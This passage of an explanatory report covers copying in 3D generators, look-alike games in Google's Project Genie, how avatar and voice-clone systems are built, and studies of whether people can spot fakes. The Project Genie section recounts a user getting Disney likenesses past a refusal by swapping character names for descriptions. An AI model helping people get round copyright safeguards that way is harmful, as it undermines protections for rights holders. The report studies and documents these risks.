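Here $m$ is the number of set-aside shapes and $n$ the number of generated ones. $U$ counts the pairs of one generated and one set-aside shape in which the generated shape is farther from the training data. With 100 shapes in each group there are 10,000 pairs, so $U$ would be about 5,000 if neither group tended to be closer to the training data. A negative score is evidence of copying.

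The scores are easier to read when converted back into pairs:

| Model | Training shapes compared | Score | Pairs in which the generated shape was closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAS-Diffusion, without a prompt | ShapeNet chairs | −7.02 | 79% |
| Wavelet Generation | ShapeNet chairs | −1.35 | 56% |
| Michelangelo | ShapeNet chairs | 9.25 | 12% |
| Michelangelo | full training set | −0.33 | 51% |
| TRELLIS, small version | full training set | −0.67 | 53% |
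| TRELLIS, largest version | full training set | −2.19 | 59% |

Two older models, LAS-Diffusion and Wavelet Generation, produced near-exact copies of chairs in their training data. Pu and colleagues conclude that recent models trained on large collections, including TRELLIS, which was trained on 500,000 objects, mostly generate new shapes.

That conclusion is reasonable for averages, but the score doesn't measure how often a model copies. Wavelet Generation produced visible replicas with a score of only −1.35, so a mild score doesn't rule out individual copies. A high score can come from badly formed shapes that resemble nothing. The method also uses only silhouettes, so it would miss a copied fabric pattern on a new chair.

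### What makes copying more or less likely

Pu and colleagues then trained their own models on up to 50,000 objects from Objaverse-XL, using the design of Tencent's Hunyuan3D 2.1 and changing one thing at a time. Larger models copied more, as did models trained past the point where quality stopped improving. Larger training sets reduced copying. Detailed prompts increased it, probably because a paragraph of description may fit only one training object, whereas "chair" fits thousands. Copying also rose moderately when they spread the same number of objects over 100 kinds instead of 16.

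Diffusion models have a setting called the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the prompt steers the result. Pu and colleagues found the most copying at moderate settings. In one test, they used the prompt "table lamp with conical lampshade and cylindrical base", the caption of a real training object. With guidance at 0, the model ignored the prompt, and the training shape nearest to its output was a cartoonish machine gun. At 3, it closely copied the training lamp, at a distance of 1,076 (lower means more similar). At 5, the distance to the nearest training shape rose to 4,202 because the model concentrated on part of the description.

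Giving each object a longer latent code reduced copying without harming quality. So did rotating training objects by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees at random, which moved the score from −3.12 to −1.66 but required 350,000 training steps instead of 200,000. Because each group contained 2,500 shapes, a small difference produced a large score. The generated shapes were closer in about 52.5% of pairs before the change and 51.4% after it. Copying was therefore modest on average even in the unmodified model, even though all the prompts came from training captions, which makes copying more likely.

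Pu and colleagues also trained an image generator on one picture of each of the same 50,000 objects. It copied its training data more than the 3D model did, perhaps because a single flat picture is easier to memorise. This is a reason to worry about streamed worlds, although video may not behave like still pictures of single objects.

Duplicates in the training data are a known cause of copying in diffusion models. In experiments with small images, *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) found that a model can memorise the repeated examples while still producing new images based on the rest. Deitke and colleagues removed about 23 million exact duplicates from Objaverse-XL. But if someone downloads a chair, moves one vertex and uploads it again, both versions stay in because their contents differ. Deitke and colleagues acknowledge that near-duplicates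 may remain, and suggest comparing rendered images to find them.

### Look-alike games in Project Genie

Google opened Project Genie to US subscribers on 29 January 2026, as Rivas, Breece and Chambers announced in *Project Genie* (2026). Peters, who had early access, quickly made playable imitations of Nintendo games. One resembled *The Legend of Zelda: Breath of the Wild*, with its hero Link paragliding. Kotaku also lists a version of *Super Mario 64* and a blend of two *Metroid Prime* games.

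Project Genie refused some requests, including a prompt that described the scenario of *Kingdom Hearts*, a game with many Disney characters. When Peters replaced the characters' names with descriptions, it produced a preview picture with convincing likenesses of Donald Duck and Goofy, but then refused to generate the world. Shortly before he published, it also stopped making *Super Mario 64* worlds, citing the "interests of third-party content providers".

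Peters asked Google why it had blocked Disney's characters but not Nintendo's. The company replied that Project Genie was an experimental prototype "designed to follow prompts a user provides" and that it was monitoring feedback. A dispute with Disney may explain the difference. Disney had sent Google a cease-and-desist letter in December 2025, and Android Authority found that Google's Gemini could still generate Disney characters on December 13 and 23.

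The ScreenHub article *Google’s Project Genie AI game creation tool is already sparking copyright takedowns* reports that other users posted clips with Mario, Link and Sega's Shadow the Hedgehog, and that copyright holders had some of them taken down. It also says the tool appeared to have no specific safeguards against copyrighted material, but Peters's experience suggests that it had some and that they were applied unevenly.

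A look-alike character doesn't by itself prove that Genie 3 memorised game footage. Project Genie draws the preview with a separate image generator, Nano Banana Pro, and users can also upload pictures, so Link's appearance could have come from either. The gliding is better evidence, because a still picture doesn't show how a character moves after a jump. Peters was surprised by it and suggested that the model had learned it from many videos of people playing the game. These tests all used Genie 3, so they don't show what Genie 4 will generate or refuse.

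### Consent, credit and opt-out tags

Objections to this kind of training go beyond exact copies. Deitke and colleagues did not notify the people whose work they collected or ask for their consent. A designer who shared a 3D chair on condition of credit gets none when a generator trained on it produces another chair, and the new file carries no licence that mentions the original. Game developers have also reacted with hostility. PC Gamer reported that the developer Rami Ismail joked about cc'ing Nintendo's lawyers after seeing the Nintendo imitations.

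Sketchfab offers creators a "NoAI" tag, and its terms forbid people to use tagged models to develop generative AI. The tag is a contractual notice, so it works only if the people who collect data read it and comply. Sketchfab introduced it in 2023, after Objaverse had already copied 800,000 Sketchfab objects, and adding it now doesn't delete those copies. The tag is also lost when someone else reposts the file on GitHub. For objects already in Objaverse-XL, the remedy is to ask the collectors to block specific ones.

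Developers reply that the material was public. Deitke and colleagues note that people on all five platforms chose to publish their files, and Google has said that it trains on public data from the open web and has added copyright controls. But a designer who publishes a chair for others to print has not obviously agreed to let a company train a commercial generator on it. Controls on output also favour famous characters, because a filter must be given things to look for, and an independent designer's chair is unlikely to be among them.

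Another reply is that a model that generates new shapes has learned from its examples without copying any one of them. Pu and colleagues' results give this some support for recent 3D generators. But it doesn't answer designers who object to their work being used without permission, because a similarity score can't settle whether permission was needed.

### Training data and provenance records

A signed provenance record, which the industry standard C2PA calls a manifest, could help a little. A manifest for the shop's chair could name the generator, give the date and list the photograph the owner supplied. Listing 500,000 training objects would be impractical, and even a complete list wouldn't identify the chairs that influenced the invented back. A valid signature also doesn't show that the manifest's statements are true or complete.

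If a manifest names the model, a reader can look up its training data, provided the developer has published it. This is possible for a model trained on Objaverse-XL but not for Genie 3. Testing for copies also requires access to the training data, so Pu and colleagues could calculate scores only for models whose training shapes they could obtain. Without that data, an outsider can tell that a streamed world copies an obscure game only by recognising the game.

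## How is an avatar of a real person made, and how much data does it take?

The furniture shop's avatar answers customers with the owner's face and voice, although the owner never recorded those answers. Like any moving digital replica, it uses a stored description of how the person looks, usually a mesh or a set of splats. It also uses a driving signal, a short list of numbers for each frame that sets the expression, gaze and head position. A renderer turns the two into pictures, and a cloned voice supplies the sound.

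The signal that drives the avatar can come from a camera pointed at the owner, from an actor or from recorded speech. But the stored appearance has to come from the owner, and researchers have worked to reduce how much footage that takes.

### A face described by a few hundred numbers

A parametric face model is one 3D mesh with adjustable settings that let it take the shape of many different faces. FLAME, a widely used one, has 5,023 vertices, and researchers built it from a large collection of 3D scans of moving heads. *Refined Geometry-guided Head Avatar Reconstruction from Monocular RGB Video* (2025) gives its formula as

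$$M(\beta,\theta,\psi) = W\big(V + B_S(\beta) + B_P(\theta) + B_E(\psi)\big)$$

$V$ is an average head. $B_S$ moves its vertices to match a person's identity $\beta$, $B_E$ moves them to match an expression $\psi$, and $B_P$ makes small corrections for the pose $\theta$. $W$ then turns the neck, jaw and eyeballs. If the owner's values of $\beta$ lower the corner of the mouth by 2 millimetres and a slight smile raises it by 3, the corner ends up 1 millimetre higher than on the average head, assuming no pose correction.

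*RealDenseFace* (2026) uses 300 numbers for identity and 118 for each frame: 100 for expression, 15 for rotations and 3 for the head's position. A minute of video at 25 frames a second therefore takes 300 numbers for the person's face shape and about 177,000 for their movements.

*ViGA-FLAME* (2026) distinguishes two ways of finding these numbers from a picture: software can adjust them until the mesh lines up with the face, or a trained network can predict them in one pass. Either way, one photograph can be ambiguous, because someone with naturally high eyebrows may look like someone who is surprised. Video helps to separate a person's features from their expression. *PerformRecast* (2026) describes a tracker that averages its identity estimates over all the frames, keeps the result fixed and then fits only the expression and pose of each frame.

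*GHARP* (Benlalah, Johari and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Apple, points out that a few hundred numbers can't describe hair or clothing well. Developers often add splats to make up for this. *RGBAvatar* (2025), for example, stores a head as a base set of splats plus a small number of standard changes to them, and mixes these changes to produce each expression.

### Filming one person for half an hour

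Meta's Codec Avatars use networks trained on detailed footage of people. An encoder compresses the face at each moment into a short expression code, and a decoder turns the code back into a 3D head. *Generative Head-Mounted Camera Captures for Photorealistic Avatars* (2025) describes a code of 256 numbers that does not depend on who the person is. In a call, cameras inside a virtual-reality headset can capture the wearer's expression to drive the avatar. *Relightable Gaussian Codec Avatars* (Saito, Schwartz and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this live with head avatars.

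Gupta, Pahuja and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Pixel Codec Avatars*, filmed each of five people with about 100 cameras while they made set expressions, moved their eyes and spoke set sentences. Training uses the same render-and-compare loop that fits splats to photographs, but adjusts the encoder and decoder instead of individual splats. The decoder produces a mesh, which suits skin, and 16,384 splats, three-quarters of them for hair. This mixture rendered in 10.9 milliseconds on Meta's Quest 3 headset, while a version with four times as many splats and no mesh took 19.3 milliseconds and looked about as good.

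For *Autoregressive Appearance Prediction for 3D Gaussian Avatars* (2026), Steiner, Chen and colleagues recorded six people for about 30 minutes each with around 250 cameras. Training one full-body avatar took 8 to 10 hours on eight high-end Nvidia chips. The recordings had to be long because the same pose can look different each time. For example, a shirt creases in a new place or hair settles differently. A large network can also learn false connections, such as one between the position of a hand and a crease in the trousers. The team therefore gave each part of the body only the pose numbers for nearby joints, and trained a second network to predict how creases and hair change from one frame to the next.

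They measured quality with the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, which compares a rendered frame with the real one pixel by pixel:

$$\text{PSNR} = -10\log_{10}(\text{MSE})$$

MSE is the average squared difference between the two pictures, with brightness measured from 0 to 1. A higher score is better, and each drop of 3 decibels means the squared error has doubled. Steiner and colleagues' avatars scored 33.0 decibels on movements left out of training, a typical error of about 2% of the brightness range. In that test, the avatars started each sequence with the correct creases and hair, which helped them a little.

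### Learning from other people first

A portrait doesn't show the back of the head or, if the mouth is closed, the teeth. A studio recording can capture both. A system that works from one photograph has to generate them from what it learned about other people, much as a 3D generator makes up the back of an armchair.

Li, Khirodkar and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Codec Avatars*, trained a model on a million ordinary videos, each showing one person. They then continued its training on recordings of 2,737 people, each filmed by 200 cameras. Given four photographs of someone new, the model builds a full-body avatar in 2.1 seconds. To find out what each kind of training contributed, Li and colleagues tested the model on people it had never seen:

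| Training data | PSNR on studio footage | PSNR on ordinary video |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary videos only | 27.5 | 27.7 |
| Studio recordings only | 29.7 | 26.6 |
| Ordinary videos, then studio recordings | 30.5 | 28.2 |

The model made sharp avatars when trained only on studio recordings, but it handled unfamiliar jackets and glasses badly. Training it only on ordinary videos covered more kinds of people and clothes but made the avatars blurry. When Li and colleagues cut the number of ordinary videos from a million to 10,000, the score on studio footage hardly changed, while the score on ordinary video fell by half a decibel. In a separate comparison, using one photograph instead of four lowered the score by 0.6 decibels on studio footage and 0.1 on ordinary video.

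The total amount of data has therefore not fallen. Other people now supply most of it, and they supply it once, during training.

Youwang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *FiCA*, another Meta paper, work from a single portrait. Their system takes about five seconds and has four stages:

1. Networks estimate which point on a standard head each pixel of the photograph shows, and lay the pixels out on a flat map of the head's surface. The map has gaps wherever the photograph shows nothing.
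2. A diffusion model uses this map to generate a complete one, with both colour and shape.
3. Another network compares a render of the result with the photograph and corrects details such as skin tone.
4. A decoder converts the result into splats that respond to expression codes.

The diffusion model was trained on data from 14,371 people, most of whom Meta recorded with iPhones. The correction stage improved the results considerably, raising the score from 19.7 to 22.3 in a test on 100 new people.

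Youwang and colleagues also measured whether the avatar still looked like the same person. A face-recognition network turns each face into a list of numbers, and the score is the cosine of the angle between two lists, $a \cdot b / (|a||b|)$, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Their avatars scored 0.59 against the original portrait, and the best of five earlier systems scored 0.43. A score of 1 is unrealistic, since even two real photographs of one person differ in light and angle. The test used only 16 people, all filmed in Meta's studio. Youwang and colleagues warn that harsh lighting or motion blur in the portrait can spoil the result.

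### Putting one person's movements on another's face

Benlalah and colleagues write an avatar as a simple sum:

$$U = C + E(w, D)$$

$U$ is the set of splats for one frame. $C$ is a fixed set that holds the person's appearance, and $E$ is a small network that calculates how to change it. The expression $w$ is 51 numbers, each for one facial action, such as opening the jaw or closing the left eye. $D$ describes how this person's face deforms.

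Training separates appearance from motion because the network uses the same $C$ for every frame of a person. $C$ can therefore hold only what stays the same between frames, and $w$ has to account for the changes. The 51 actions also mean the same thing for everybody, so software can measure $w$ from an actor raising an eyebrow, combine it with the shop owner's $C$ and $D$, and make the owner's face raise an eyebrow. The finished video doesn't show whose movements drove it, so identifying that person is a separate problem.

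Benlalah and colleagues tested such transfers by comparing the measured expression on the resulting face with the actor's. The average distance between the two was 0.054, compared with 0.060 for each of two earlier systems. The improvement is modest, and they had to rebuild both earlier systems themselves because neither had public code.

The separation isn't perfect. People smile in different ways, and when Benlalah and colleagues removed $D$, the identity score fell from 0.67 to 0.59. The 51 numbers also leave out the body, so without a correction, shoulders and clothes flickered as the face moved. Steiner and colleagues found that the appearance part of their model included some changes that the pose could explain.

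### Driving a face with speech

In a talking head, audio drives the movement. According to the survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), an early system called Wav2Lip changed only the mouth in an existing video. SadTalker later predicted expression and head-pose numbers for a 3D face model, and diffusion models such as EMO generated whole portrait videos directly from audio.

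VASA-1, which Microsoft researchers presented in 2024, was an important advance because it worked in real time. Its inputs were one portrait and a speech recording. A diffusion model turned the speech into codes for facial movement and head motion, and a decoder combined these codes with the portrait. Li and colleagues learn the expression codes for their 3D avatars in a similar way.

*EmbodiedHead* (Zhang, Shen and Li, 2026) also generates the motion first and renders the face afterwards. At each frame, the model receives a signal indicating whether the avatar is speaking or listening, which stops the mouth from moving while the customer talks.

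These systems have become much faster. *LeapTalk* (2026) generates video in short chunks from one picture and a stream of audio, using a single diffusion step for each chunk, and reaches up to 200 frames a second on one graphics chip. The output is ordinary video with no 3D head behind it, so a viewer can't walk round the avatar.

A high frame rate doesn't guarantee a quick reply. Some systems need to receive the sound that comes just after a frame before they can finish that frame. *AvatarForcing* (2026) gives the resulting wait, in seconds, as

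$$T = \frac{(L-1)\,B}{25}$$

The system processes $L$ blocks of $B$ frames at a time, and the video runs at 25 frames a second. With four blocks of three frames, the wait is 0.36 seconds, however fast the chip is. *AVTR-1* (2026) describes software that meets other requirements of live conversation by continuing to produce frames while nobody speaks, keeping sound and picture in sync and handling interruptions.

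### Speed and quality compared

| System | Input from the person | Time to build | Frames per second | Output | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RealDenseFace* (face model) | video from one camera | fitted live | real time | 3D face shape without hair | none, shape only |
| Gupta and colleagues | about 2,000 frames, about 100 cameras | not stated | about 92 on a headset | 3D head | 27.7 to 30.1 |
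| Steiner and colleagues | about 30 minutes, about 250 cameras | 8 to 10 hours | not stated | 3D body | 33.0 |
| Li and colleagues | four photographs | 2.1 seconds | 586 | 3D body | 27.5 to 27.8 |
| Youwang and colleagues | one photograph | about 5 seconds | real time | 3D head | 24.5 |
| Benlalah and colleagues | one photograph | prepared once in advance | 690 on an iPhone | 3D head and shoulders | 20.8 |
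| *LeapTalk* | one picture, plus speech | none | up to 200 | video only | not comparable |

The quality scores support the broad conclusion that hours of work on studio footage still give a closer match than a photograph does, but they don't rank the systems precisely. Gupta and colleagues and Youwang and colleagues scored only the face, while Li and colleagues scored the whole person. Li and colleagues' model got 30.5 on studio footage in one comparison and 27.5 in another because the test procedure differed. PSNR is also a poor measure for talking heads. The models generate their own blinks and nods, so a convincing frame needn't match any real one.

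The highest frame rates leave out part of the work. Benlalah and colleagues' system runs at 522 frames a second on a data-centre chip when only the animation step is counted, and at about 308 when rendering is included, which is still far more than a video call needs. A newer system, *GauBlend* (2026), from November, animates a 3D head made from one photograph at 114 frames a second.

### Cloning the voice

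Voice cloning relies on a similar separation. A text-to-speech model trained on many speakers takes the words from the text and the voice from a short recording of the owner. *PilotTTS* (2026) used about 200,000 hours of speech for training, equal to almost 23 years of continuous talking.

As with faces, researchers measure the likeness by having a network compute a list of numbers from each voice and taking the cosine between the two lists. On a standard English test, PilotTTS scored 0.815 and *Confucius4-TTS* (2026) scored 0.700. On another test, *Confucius4-TTS* scored at least 0.72 in each of 11 languages.

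Cloning a voice takes only a small amount of speech from its owner, though systems differ. In *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026), likeness rose with the length of the recording up to four seconds and then levelled off. The same system can generate speech in a language other than that of the recording, but likeness then falls by about 0.05. Listeners rated clones from *MambaVoiceCloning* (2026) at an average of 3.87 for two-second recordings and 4.03 for eight-second ones, a gap not much larger than the margin of error. *Alania-2* (2026), a Turkish system, gained more from extra speech. Its score rose from 0.56 with five seconds to between 0.64 and 0.67 with 20 to 30 seconds, but with a minute of speech its output became badly garbled.

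Some systems now generate the voice and the face together. *Hallo-Live* (2026) produces speech and matching video from a written prompt in real time.

Many people have already published a portrait and half a minute of speech, so making a basic replica of them no longer requires a studio visit or their cooperation. This makes the technology useful to fraudsters.

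## What goes wrong when generated worlds, objects and characters carry no label?

A missing label does more harm when people can't tell that a voice, a face or a street is synthetic. In most experiments from 2025 and 2026, people did only somewhat better than chance at spotting synthetic material. Researchers have tested faces, voices, talking people and short video clips, but nobody seems to have published a test of whether people can tell a generated 3D scene from a captured one.

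### Can people tell?

*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people can spot fake videos of one person speaking, the form in which viewers usually see a talking avatar. About 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, watched silent five-second clips, half of them fake, and marked each one as real or fake. They caught 52.6% of the fakes from seven recent video generators, compared with 74.5% and 69.8% in two collections that rely more on face-swapping and face-animation tools. They recognised 76.0% of the real clips.

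The paper's subtitle is "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore", and it calls 52.6% barely above chance. That is a little too gloomy. The volunteers also marked 24% of the real clips as fake, so if they had seen no difference at all, they would have caught only about 24% of the fakes. Psychologists allow for this with a measure called sensitivity:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

$H$ is the share of fakes that people call fake, and $F$ is the share of real clips they call fake. The function $z$ turns each share into a position on a bell curve, so that $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. A $d'$ of 0 means that people can't tell fakes from real clips. Here $d'$ is $0.07 - (-0.71)$, or about 0.8, so people have a weak but real ability to tell them apart.

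Detection rates also varied widely between generators. Volunteers caught 76.5% of the clips from Grok Imagine 1.0 and 47.5% of those from Google's Veo 3.1. They caught 25.2% of the clips that the open model LTX 2.3 generated from the first frame of a real video, which means they could barely tell these clips from real videos. Each figure is based on little more than a hundred answers.

*Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) showed people everyday scenes from Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney alongside real footage of the same topics. *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025) used nature, film and historical clips. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) showed each face for 2.75 seconds and played each voice once. Two studies of portraits, *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025)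 and *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026), got very different results. Someone guessing at random would score 50% on any of these tests.

| Study | People | What they judged | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shykula and colleagues | about 118 | one person speaking, silent video | 64% (average of real and fake) |
| Xue and colleagues | 973 | everyday scenes, silent video | 62.5% |
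| Sarfraz and colleagues | 87 | nature, film and history, silent video | 60% |
| Ivory and colleagues | 172 | faces | 65.5% |
| Ivory and colleagues | 172 | cloned voices | 54.0% |
| *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* | not stated | portraits | 54% |
| *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* | 1,664 | portraits | 85% |

The choice of pictures probably explains much of the gap between the two portrait studies. The 85% study used ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 and showed twice as many AI portraits as real ones, so a tendency to answer "AI" may have raised participants' scores. In *Is this real?* (Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), 2,203 students did about as well as chance on faces from StyleGAN2, a much older generator, after the researchers had removed fakes with visible flaws. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), only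 82 of 320 synthetic faces reliably looked artificial to raters. Someone who wants to deceive can also generate many pictures and post the most convincing one.

Pooling many people's opinions helps to detect fakes, up to a point. In *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection*, Hasan, Saha and colleagues (2026) had 271 people rate talking-head videos and averaged the ratings for each clip. When a real clip and a fake were picked at random, the fake had the more suspicious average about 93% of the time. But the averages flagged only 47.5% of the fakes from the newest methods in the test, which included VASA-1 and all date from 2024 or earlier.

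Cloned voices are harder to judge than faces, at least when people hear or see them one at a time. Ivory and colleagues found a sensitivity of 0.20 for voices and 0.85 for faces, and skill with one hardly predicted skill with the other. Listeners do better when they can compare a clone with a real recording. In *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), people heard the two side by side and mistook the best system's clone for the real one in 27% to 36% of rounds, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Many noticed that the clone lacked the background sounds of a real room.

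Listeners often mistake a cloned voice for the person it copies. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* found that the typical listener judged a clone and its original to be the same speaker 83% of the time. In *VIPBench* (2026), 41% of answers called the two voices different. But a person's own voice varies, and listeners also gave that answer for roughly a fifth of pairs of genuine recordings of one speaker.

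People are poor judges of how well they can spot AI-generated content. For voices, Ivory and colleagues found that confidence did not predict accuracy. Xue and colleagues found that participants ranked themselves on average 12.8 percentile points too high. Overconfident participants also said they were more willing to send the clips to family or friends, though this correlation does not show that overconfidence caused the willingness.

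Laboratory tests may overstate or understate how well people spot fakes in everyday life. Participants knew that some items were fake, while a person scrolling through a feed usually isn't looking for fakes. On the other hand, most tests removed the sound and all context, such as who posted the clip.

Detection software did not clearly do better. Shykula and colleagues ran nine published detectors on their clips and measured how often each rated a random fake clip as more suspicious than a random real one. The scores ranged from 44% to 70%, where guessing would score 50%. Retraining the best detector on clips from one newer generator raised its score above 93% for three commercial systems, but the score for a fourth stayed at about 70%. Retraining it on a different generator's clips made it worse on average.

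The nearest evidence for 3D scenes is indirect. In *Habitat-GS* (2026), 88 people ranked pictures of splat scenes and mesh scenes by realism, and the splat scenes ranked higher in 62% of the comparisons, but nobody was asked to pick out a real place. Results from short clips may not apply to 3D scenes, because a visitor who can walk around a scene may catch mistakes that no single view shows, such as the castle tower that changed shape in Google's Genie 4 footage. Someone who sees only a recording of the walk loses that advantage.

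### Views of real places

On 30 July 2026 Google added a "create image" button to Google Earth. A user could zoom in on a real place and generate a new picture of it in seconds, based on Google's satellite, aerial and 3D data. The Straits Times' *‘Irresponsible’: Google rolls back new satellite image AI tool after backlash* (2026) describes tests in which the news agency AFP used the button to fake an explosion in Paris, a nuclear site in Iran and a bomb crater in Russia. NHPR's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026) shows an image of fires on Kharg Island, Iran's oil terminal, that NPR generated. Google withdrew the feature after one day.

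Journalists made those pictures to show the danger, but the Tehran Times, a state-aligned Iranian newspaper, published a fake as news. In March 2026 it posted a satellite image that it said showed destroyed US radar equipment at a base in Qatar. According to the Taipei Times (2026), researchers said the picture was an AI-altered Google Earth image of a base in Bahrain.

Forgers altered satellite pictures long before generative AI, as Tech Policy Press' *Google Earth AI Fiasco Underscores Why Tech Firms Must Listen* acknowledges, but doing so now takes less effort. The Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* points out that an image of a fake missile base takes a minute to make, the same as an image of a planned building.

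All these fakes were flat pictures. There seems to be no documented case of people mistaking a recording of a generated walkable world for footage of a real place, but the tools for making such a recording are on sale. The Decoder's *Google pairs its Genie world model with Street View* describes a "B&W film" style for the worlds that Project Genie builds from Street View, and a demonstration of the Fort Worth Stockyards in Texas as they might have looked in the 1920s. A few seconds of such footage, without the menu around it, could pass for archive film.

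The same risk arose with a real historical source when Starling Lab fed the Dorothea Lange photograph into Project Genie. Starling Lab's writer could tell the photographed part from the invented part only by knowing the original. Starling Lab found no metadata on the result in February 2026, so a journalist or archivist who received a recording would have had nothing in the file to show that it was generated. The SynthID watermark on Genie 4's output helps anyone who runs the detector, but not a viewer who only watches the clip.

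Sarfraz and colleagues tested something close to this by using software to extend real clips beyond the edges of the frame. Viewers identified the extended clips as AI 49% of the time, but only 32% of the time when the scene was historical. The historical group had only two clips, so the lower figure is weak evidence.

### Things for sale and files in archives

The AI model invented the back of the furniture shop's 3D armchair. If the real chair has a seam or a bare plywood panel there, a customer who turned the 3D chair round before buying has a fair complaint. A virtual tour of a flat could go wrong in the same way. If an estate agent supplies one photograph of a living room, the generator might add a second window or a hallway that the flat doesn't have. There seems to be no well-documented case of a buyer being misled by a generated 3D model or tour. The risk exists even when the seller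 is honest, because the generators invent what the photographs don't show.

A plain "AI-generated" notice would only partly fix this. The buyer wants to know which parts of the chair or flat the model made up, and the notice wouldn't distinguish an accurate front from an invented back.

A splat file holds the same kinds of numbers whether software fitted them to photographs of a real church or a model generated the church from a sentence. A point cloud from Atlas is also the same type of file as a laser scan. If someone uploads a generated temple to a heritage archive as a scan, the archivist will have to rely on the uploader's word or on knowledge of the building. A marketplace customer who pays extra for a character that an artist supposedly sculpted by hand has the same problem. There is no well-documented case of either, though an undetected case would leave no record. The archive might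 suffer more than the customer, because other people would measure and cite the false scan for years.

### Invented characters, children and the dead

When a generated character answers questions in real time, users may be unsure whether they are talking to a person. The detection experiments are little help here because their participants judged faces, voices or short clips, and none of them held a conversation. The experiments also don't show how well children would do, because Ivory and colleagues tested people aged 18 to 30, Sarfraz and colleagues tested people aged 18 to 70, and Xue and colleagues tested US adults.

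Ferrara (2026) argues in *The Generative AI Paradox* that conversation makes synthetic characters more persuasive than pictures, because a program can build rapport and adjust to each reply. The argument is plausible but not backed by measurement. The documented deception Ferrara cites, a faked video meeting in Hong Kong in 2024, relied on imitating colleagues the victim knew. There is no documented case of a child being harmed by mistaking an unlabelled 3D character for a person, but fact-checkers are also unlikely to record cases of children confiding in a character for months.

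Recreations of real attacks and of dead people can hurt even people who know the content is synthetic. AFP's fake explosion in Paris shows that a user could easily have produced such a scene in a real city. Making a walkable version of an actual attack would take only a photograph of the street and a prompt, unless the company's filters refused it. There seems to be no recorded case of anyone doing this with a world generator. The DRCF heard about avatars of dead people for grief counselling, where the family presumably knows what the avatar is. A label would stop a stranger from mistaking such an avatar for old footage, but it wouldn't help a relative who objects to the avatar's existence.

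### Real recordings dismissed as fake

If people know that convincing fakes exist, they can doubt genuine evidence too. Ferrara writes that a society can fail by believing convincing fabrications or by believing nothing. The second failure benefits people caught on camera, who can call the recording AI. Donald Trump did something similar in August 2024, when he falsely claimed that the Harris campaign had used AI to fake the crowd in a photograph of one of its rallies.

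Experiments show that people already doubt some genuine footage. Shykula and colleagues' volunteers called 24% of genuine clips fake, and viewers in Sarfraz and colleagues' study recognised real nature footage only 48% of the time. Across that study, viewers answered "AI" for about 36% of the real clips and 57% of the generated ones, slightly under half overall. These figures don't support Sarfraz and colleagues' conclusion that people have a general bias towards assuming videos are synthetic. The bias appears only with nature scenes. Ivory and colleagues found the opposite bias, towards "real", for both faces and voices.

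People can also become more sceptical without getting better at spotting fakes. Ivory and colleagues describe earlier training on synthetic faces that had this effect. They also report an experiment in which real voices sounded less real to listeners who heard them alongside good clones. If this holds outside the laboratory, large numbers of unlabelled clones would lower trust in genuine recordings, even among people who were never fooled by a clone.

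Satellite pictures are a special case because investigators use them to check other evidence. Ross Burley of the Centre for Information Resilience told AFP that trust in such imagery took decades to build and could collapse overnight. "Overnight" is a strong word for the effect of a feature that was available for one day. But someone accused of building a missile base can now claim that an image generator made the picture, and the analyst has to spend time proving that it is real.

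### Does fiction deceive anybody?

Many game makers would say that these problems don't concern them, because a dragon or a generated castle is not a claim about the world.

In most games, unlabelled generated content misleads nobody. The player chose to enter an invented place, expects everything in it to be invented, and makes no decisions outside the game based on what it shows. The same is true of a Project Genie user who types a prompt and explores the result alone. A buyer who wants to support artists may still care whether an artist or a model made a game's castle, and some game stores have disclosure rules for that reason.

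The argument that "it's only a simulation" weakens when a user relies on the world for facts. A student who explores ancient Rome or the 1920s Stockyards to learn what was there knows that a computer made the picture, but can't tell which buildings are based on evidence.

The argument that people already know the content is fiction fails once a recording leaves the place where everyone understood it. Axios' *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry* (2026) reports that Google defended its Google Earth feature in a similar way, saying that the generated images carried watermarks and didn't appear in the main Google Earth for others to see. Both points may be true, but Google also said that people were sharing screenshots that appeared to break its rules, and someone who sees one on social media doesn't see the tool that made it.

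In late August 2026, President Trump shared an AI video of a US strike on Kharg Island that had not happened. Walker (2026) reported in *Trump Shares AI Video* that it was unclear whether he believed the video was real. Its maker may have meant it as fantasy or as propaganda, but by then the difference no longer mattered to viewers.

Labels would not have resolved every such case. Full Fact's *Compilation video shared of ‘US strikes on Iran’* (2026) examined a video that mixed fake clips with genuine older footage from Lebanon and Gaza. An "AI-generated" label could have exposed only the clips that came from a generator. The genuine footage was also misleading because its caption gave the wrong country and war.

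## How are avatars used to impersonate people?

A digital replica can deceive people in a recorded video, on a live call or inside a virtual world. A recorded video is the simplest to fake because the replica doesn't have to respond to anyone, whereas an impostor on a live call has to stay convincing while talking with the victim.

### Recorded advertisements

In the summer of 2025, 86-year-old Judy Skene of Sault Ste. Marie, Ontario, saw a Facebook advertisement in which Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, seemed to promote a cryptocurrency platform. The figure in the video told her the Bank of Canada would back an investment of C$350, and she paid. A caller then told her the money had already tripled. Over the next few months she put in everything she had, including C$300,000 from mortgaging her flat, while a fake online account showed her money almost doubling. After her final payment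 the calls stopped, and she had lost C$900,000 (Foran, 2026, *Ontario senior bilked out of $900K after falling victim to crypto scam*).

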